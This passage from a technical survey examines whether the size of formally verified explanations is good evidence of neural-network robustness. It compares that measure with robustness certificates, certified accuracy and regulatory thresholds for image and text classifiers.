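SST trains the network to have small explanations, and their size depends partly on the choice of $\xi$. Size therefore stops being the independent evidence of robustness that it can be in an ordinary network. The network can produce small explanations by becoming robust, since attacking almost all the pixels during training closely resembles adversarial training. It can also do so by letting a few pixels decide the prediction, which makes the prediction easy to attack through those pixels. When the other pixels are set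 to zero, a third possibility is that the choice of remaining pixels itself signals the class, as it may have done in the experiments of Carter and colleagues.

Training a network with SST doesn't make a proof that a set is sufficient any less valid, but it does make a short set weaker evidence that the network is robust. To check robustness, an evaluator would need to measure something the training did not reward directly, such as the number of pixels an attacker has to change. Testing the network with an empty set, or with random sets of the same size, would also show how much the chosen pixels contribute.

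### Changes that a feature count misses

Making a photograph slightly brighter can change every pixel, which is the largest possible change in L0, although a person may not notice it. A sufficient set gives no guarantee against such a change unless the set is empty, because the guarantee holds only if the pixels in the set keep their values. An empty explanation at an L∞ bound of 0.05 covers brightening by up to 0.05. But moving a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which exceeds almost any L∞ bound, and rotation has a similar effect at sharp edges.

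Carter and colleagues' three types of network needed less than 5% of the pixels in a clean image to classify it confidently, with the rest masked. They still lost between 20 and 23 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as motion blur and random noise. These small sufficient sets were therefore a poor guide to robustness against corruption. Training and testing with a random 20% of pixels missing raised accuracy on the corrupted images by five to six points and made the sufficient sets larger. In this case, larger sets went with more robustness, though part of the increase in size could come from lower confidence, since a less confident network needs more pixels to reach the same threshold.

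Pixel counts also depend on resolution. Carter and colleagues kept 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, which is about 51 pixels, while their ImageNet network needed 9%, which is more than 8,000. Kelly and colleagues report size as a share of the image for this reason. Shares are easier to compare, but they do not show how many pixels an attacker would have to change.

The definitions let each free feature vary independently of the others. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a person's age limits how many years they can have worked. Changing features separately therefore produces images that look like noise and impossible combinations of age and work experience. Kelly and colleagues note that nearly every masked image in their experiments was unlike the training data. A network's answer on such an image may show how it handles strange inputs rather than which pixels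 it normally uses.

### Grouped features and realistic inputs

Grouping pixels reduces some of these problems. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and blurs those outside the explanation. A set of superpixels counts as sufficient if the network's score for the class stays above 90% of its original value. These explanations are easier to read, and a blurred background is less unnatural than scattered pixels on grey. But their size depends on how finely the algorithm divides the image, and they cover only one kind of blur. Kelly and colleagues criticise a similar definition because another class can overtake the original class while the original's score is still above the threshold.

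Grouping pixels into patches is more useful for certificates. If no change confined to two patches can flip the prediction, then no change to two pixels can, because two pixels lie in at most two patches. But changing a single patch may flip a prediction that would withstand changes to dozens of separate pixels.

Restricting changes to realistic inputs deals more directly with impossible combinations. Izza and Marques-Silva note that the definition of robustness can be limited to permitted inputs, an approach already used in some work on formal explanations. But this restriction can improve both sizes without any change to the classifier. Suppose that features 1 and 3 always occur together in the five-feature classifier from the first section, which has weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4. Holding feature 3 fixed then guarantees feature 1, and their combined weight reaches the threshold.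 The smallest sufficient set therefore shrinks from two features to one. The smallest change that flips the answer grows from two features to three, because removing feature 1 also requires removing feature 3.

These better figures hold only if the condition holds, as with the network in the second section that controls a system over time. Someone who can remove features 1 and 2 while leaving feature 3 in place still needs only two changes.

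To test robustness to rotation or lighting, one can vary the angle or the brightness instead of individual pixels. A verifier or a search can then look for the smallest rotation that changes the prediction, which is a meaningful measure of robustness to rotation. The number of features in an explanation does not matter in this test because only the angle varies.

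## Could explanation size be used to judge a system safe?

At any given ε, only an explanation of size zero supports the claim that a prediction withstands every change of up to ε, and a robustness certificate already does this. For any other size, a developer, auditor or regulator would have to decide how small is small enough, because the definition of an explanation doesn't set a threshold.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level and, where appropriate, to be protected against adversarial examples. It sets no numerical level and does not mention explanation size. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, and a robustness certificate is a proof of this kind.

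### A threshold with a reason behind it

Suppose a regulator approves a traffic-sign classifier only if its explanations contain at most 50 pixels. Nothing about road conditions would justify this limit, because changing a single pixel may overturn a prediction that has a one-pixel explanation. It is easier to justify requiring that predictions withstand changes up to a certain size. If the largest sticker that a vandal is likely to put on a sign covers 40 pixels, the classifier should withstand any change to 40 pixels, and showing that it does requires a certificate.

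The regulator also has to decide how many inputs must pass. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and a verifier proves robust at the required bound. If it is 95% at 40 pixels, the classifier reads 95% of the test signs correctly no matter what sticker of that size is put on them. The other 5% include signs that the classifier misreads even without a sticker, signs that a sticker can make it misread, and signs for which the verifier found no proof.

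Whether 95% is enough depends on how often people tamper with signs, how much harm a misread sign causes and what other safeguards the car has. Certified accuracy can be used in that judgment, but a fall in mean explanation size from 180 pixels to 130 cannot, because it doesn't show how many attacks would fail. Certified accuracy also reveals a classifier that gives every input the same answer, because it counts only correct predictions.

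### Choosing ε

A developer who is free to choose ε can make every explanation on a test set empty by setting ε below the smallest robust radius. Certified accuracy has the same weakness, since a small enough ε makes it almost equal to ordinary accuracy. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation method gives no automatic guidance on ε, so people who know the application have to choose it.

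A developer could justify ε by measuring the disturbances the system will meet. For camera noise, this could mean photographing each sign many times and setting ε slightly above the largest difference between two photographs of the same sign. The value of ε should be too small to change what people see in the image, because a classifier shouldn't keep its answer once the image shows something else. The norm also has to suit the threat. An L∞ bound of 0.05 may describe camera noise well, but a sticker changes a few pixels by much more than that.

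Plotting certified accuracy against ε lets readers choose the bound that matters for their use. One can plot explanation size in the same way, but this takes far more computation, because each point may need hundreds of robustness checks per image, whereas certified accuracy needs one.

### The worst inputs

Certified accuracy is an average, so it can hide a dangerous weakness. If stop signs make up 5% of the test images, a classifier can have a certified accuracy of 95% even if it has no certified stop signs. Reporting certified accuracy for each class would reveal this.

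*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives such a breakdown for proxy certificates, a substitute that needs less computation and whose guarantee holds on average over inputs. It reports the risk of false approval separately for the best and worst 100 classes of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, it also divides this risk by the share of inputs that the proxy approves, which gives the probability that an approved input was approved falsely. This probability can be much higher than the risk over all inputs. If the proxy approves 10% of inputs and false approvals make up 1% of all inputs, one approval in ten is false.

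A fragile prediction can have a very short explanation, so looking for the largest explanations is not a reliable way to find the most fragile inputs. Distances to counterfactuals are more useful for this because, although a search may miss the nearest counterfactual, a short distance always comes with an actual input that changes the prediction. None of these measures covers untested inputs.

### Attackers and developers who know the metric

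A certificate holds against every attacker who stays within its bound, including one who has read the proof. The attacker can still leave the bound, for example by rotating the sign. A nonempty sufficient set gives less protection, since nothing stops an attacker from changing the pixels in it. Publishing the set may help the attacker. If three pixels are sufficient within ε, every adversarial example within ε must change at least one of them, so the attacker knows which pixels to try first.

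Developers have an incentive to raise their scores, and they can train a network to give short explanations without making it robust. A poor search for counterfactuals also overstates robustness, because it makes them look farther away than they are. Certified accuracy is harder to inflate because a poor verifier lowers it. A developer could still choose a convenient ε or an easy test set, so an independent auditor should choose both.

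### Comparing models

Explanation sizes are hard to compare between models because they depend on how the explanations are computed. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of how well small language models find sufficient sets for yes/no decisions. Its checking program lists every subset-minimal sufficient set for a decision and counts how many more features the model's answer has than the smallest of these sets. This works for decisions with few features, but an image classifier has too many possible sets to list.

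Certificates can also be hard to compare. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) studied text classifiers with two kinds of certificate, one that covers only replaced tokens (words or parts of words) and one that also covers inserted and deleted tokens. A certificate for two changes covers many more texts if the changes can include insertions and deletions. The researchers therefore counted the texts that each certificate covers, and reported that their method increased the median count by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

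That number sounds more impressive than the change in radius that produced it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a certificate for two replacements in a 100-token text covers about 12 trillion texts, most of them nonsense. Certifying seven replacements instead of two would increase the count by about 30 orders of magnitude. The certified radius increased by over 50% on average, a figure that is easier to interpret.

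### Weighing errors by the harm they cause

Misreading a stop sign as "no passing" is less dangerous than misreading it as a speed limit of 60 km/h, but ordinary robustness measures treat all wrong classes alike. ViTaX, the method of Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, lets the user choose one critical wrong class, $t$. For an image that the network correctly assigns to class $y$, it works as follows:

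1. Rank the pixels by how strongly a small change in each one affects the score for $t$, with the most influential first.
2. Let a number of pixels from the top of the ranking change by up to ε, and keep the rest fixed.
3. Use a verifier to bound the scores for $y$ and $t$. If the lowest possible score for $y$ is above the highest possible score for $t$, try a longer list of pixels. Otherwise, try a shorter one.
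4. Return the longest list that passes, $A$.

The search takes about ten verifier calls for a 784-pixel image. It proves that no combination of changes of up to ε to the pixels in $A$ can make the network score $t$ above $y$. The network could still predict a third class, and an attacker could still produce $t$ by changing pixels outside $A$. The result is a certificate against $t$ only if $A$ contains every pixel.

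Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that a larger $A$ means a more robust prediction, because $A$ contains the pixels that may change. Yet in their experiments they treat a smaller set as better because it is more focused. On MNIST, ViTaX's $A$ had an average of 121 pixels, compared with 472 in VeriX's explanations. But those 472 pixels must stay fixed, so VeriX let the other 312 change, more than ViTaX did, while ruling out every wrong class. This was possible partly because VeriX frees the least influential pixels first.

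Counting fewer pixels as better also gives a weaker verifier a better score. On a small MNIST network, an exact verifier proved that an average of 130 pixels could change safely, while an approximate one proved this for only 111, which is the better result by the paper's criterion. Increasing ε has a similar effect. Raising it from 25/255 to 55/255 on the same convolutional network reduced the average set from 476 pixels to 238.

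ViTaX's focus on one dangerous error would be more useful for judging safety if every pixel could change. A developer could then report the largest ε at which a verifier rules out the critical class, and a regulator could require a larger ε for more harmful errors. The regulator would also need to know what kind of guarantee the verifier gives. For deeper networks, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used CP-Star, a verifier from a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so those results may not be strict proofs.

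### Verified explanations for text

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applies verified explanations to text classifiers. The user gives each word a penalty, and an optimal robust explanation is a sufficient set of words with the lowest total penalty. If all the penalties are equal, it is a minimum explanation.

One of the two algorithms uses the link between sufficient and contrastive sets. It proposes a set of words, and a verifier looks for a change to the other words that flips the prediction. If the verifier finds one, the changed words form a contrastive set. The algorithm then proposes the smallest set that includes at least one word from every contrastive set found so far. Every sufficient set must meet this condition, so the first proposal for which the verifier finds no such change is optimal. Attacks that change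 only a few words speed up the search, because small contrastive sets rule out more proposals.

Choosing a bound is harder for text than for images. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word. In one example, a ten-word review of a *Lord of the Rings* film needed all ten words in its explanation when ε was 0.1. For most experiments, La Malfa and colleagues instead found the $k$ words with the nearest embeddings and let the original word's embedding vary within the smallest box containing them. They found $k$ easier to interpret than ε. An auditor can at least read the list of nearby words and judge whether they are reasonable replacements.

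They also tested Anchors, a popular tool that looks for words that preserve a prediction with high probability when the other words vary at random. The table gives this probability, called precision, and the share of explanations that a verifier proved sufficient within the box.

| Network and data | Average precision | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
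| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Most of these explanations passed almost every random test but failed against a deliberately chosen change. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors does not guarantee robustness to such changes, and they used their own method to find the fewest words that would have to be added to the explanations to guarantee it.

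Their networks were small, and the texts had at most 100 words. Wu and colleagues later applied VeriX+ to a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Ranking tokens by bound propagation reduced the average explanation from 20.0 tokens to 15.0. These averages cover only reviews longer than 500 tokens and exclude explanations of 50 tokens or more, so they don't describe the network's explanations in general. The guarantee covers only changes that move a word's embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05. If no other word lies that close, the guarantee does not cover any actual replacement of the word.

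Wu and colleagues say their method does not yet scale to large language models. They also say there is no consensus on whether explanation size is the best measure of an explanation's quality, and suggest asking people to evaluate explanations instead. Faster methods have not reached the scale of large language models either. De Palma and colleagues report meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units, which are still tiny compared with current language models.

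### What certificates for language models guarantee

Like random ablation for images, AdaptDel relies on a vote. It classifies thousands of copies of a text, each with randomly chosen tokens deleted, and returns the most common answer. If $r$ tokens differ between two texts of the same length and the deletion rate is $p$, all $r$ disappear with probability $p^r$, and what remains is the same in both cases. At a fixed rate, replacing $r$ tokens can therefore lower the leading class's share of the vote by at most

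$$1 - p^r.$$

At a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous vote can certify six replacements, because $0.9^6$ is about 0.53. At 95%, it can certify 13. Long texts can often lose more of their tokens and still be classified, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length. As with random ablation, its certificates are statistical and cover only the voting classifier. Huang and colleagues also point out that counting edits is only a substitute for measuring changes in meaning. Adding the word "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the correct answer.

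*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers built on large language models against word replacements. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The method then makes many copies, replaces random words in each with similar ones, discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from the rest, and takes a vote. With two classes, it certifies a prediction against a given number of changed words if the leading class's share of the vote, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds $0.5 + \gamma\Delta$. $\Delta$ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word, as in random ablation, and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how stable the text's meaning is under these replacements.

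The certificate depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps five, and an attacker may change two. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.45, and the leading class needs about 95% of the votes if $\gamma = 1$ but only 72% if $\gamma = 0.5$. If $\gamma = 0$, any majority would certify any number of changes. An auditor would need evidence that the chosen $\gamma$ holds in the worst case.

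Replacing words with synonyms creates another problem, because a synonym still carries information about the word it replaced. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies may contain synonyms of "polite" instead. The certified number also applies to the shortened text, and changing a word in the original could affect which words the language model keeps.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee, for disturbances not designed to cause an error. When its method certifies an example, it guarantees that the proportion of altered versions that fail will not exceed a stated limit, which the paper sets at 0.1. That failure rate may be acceptable for typing errors, but an attacker who can try many versions would look for one that fails.

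Certificates for a single classification don't carry over directly to generated text, because each token affects the ones that follow. A certificate for the fifth token may assume that the first four stay the same, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes the second. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses this problem for attackers who tamper with the training data. It introduces targeted partition aggregation, which combines votes from several models to certify that the attacker cannot cause a specified harmful output. Depending on the version, the certificate covers a single token, a phrase or several turns of a conversation.

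Like ViTaX, this method distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. A certificate that the output will stay exactly the same treats any different opening word as a failure, even if the new sentence means the same thing. A certificate against a specified output avoids this, but someone has to list the harmful outputs in advance, and the certificate gives no guarantee about harmful text not on the list.

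### Where explanation size is useful now

Verified explanations can help developers find errors in small models, though which features an explanation contains usually matters more than how many. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, a network classified a film review as negative although the review called the film "not nearly as dreadful as expected". The explanation suggested that the network had treated "not" as a sign of a negative review instead of combining it with "dreadful".

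The method can also check whether a decision depends on words that should be irrelevant, such as a director's name. The user excludes those words from the explanation. If no sufficient set exists without them, changing them within the permitted bound can flip the prediction, so they form a contrastive set. In one film review, a network's decision depended in this way on the names of people involved in the film.

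Explanation size is more useful for comparing versions of the same small model. After retraining a network, a developer can recompute explanations for the same inputs with the same settings, counting empty explanations as size zero. A large increase for one input is a reason to look for adversarial examples near that input.

Size can also help select inputs for human review, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments with images from outside the training data. A threshold is easier to justify here because it can depend on the reviewers' workload. If they can check 5% of ordinary inputs, the developer can set the threshold at the size that 5% of ordinary explanations exceed. Because VeriX+ is slow, this method would suit a loan application or a medical scan better than a moving car.
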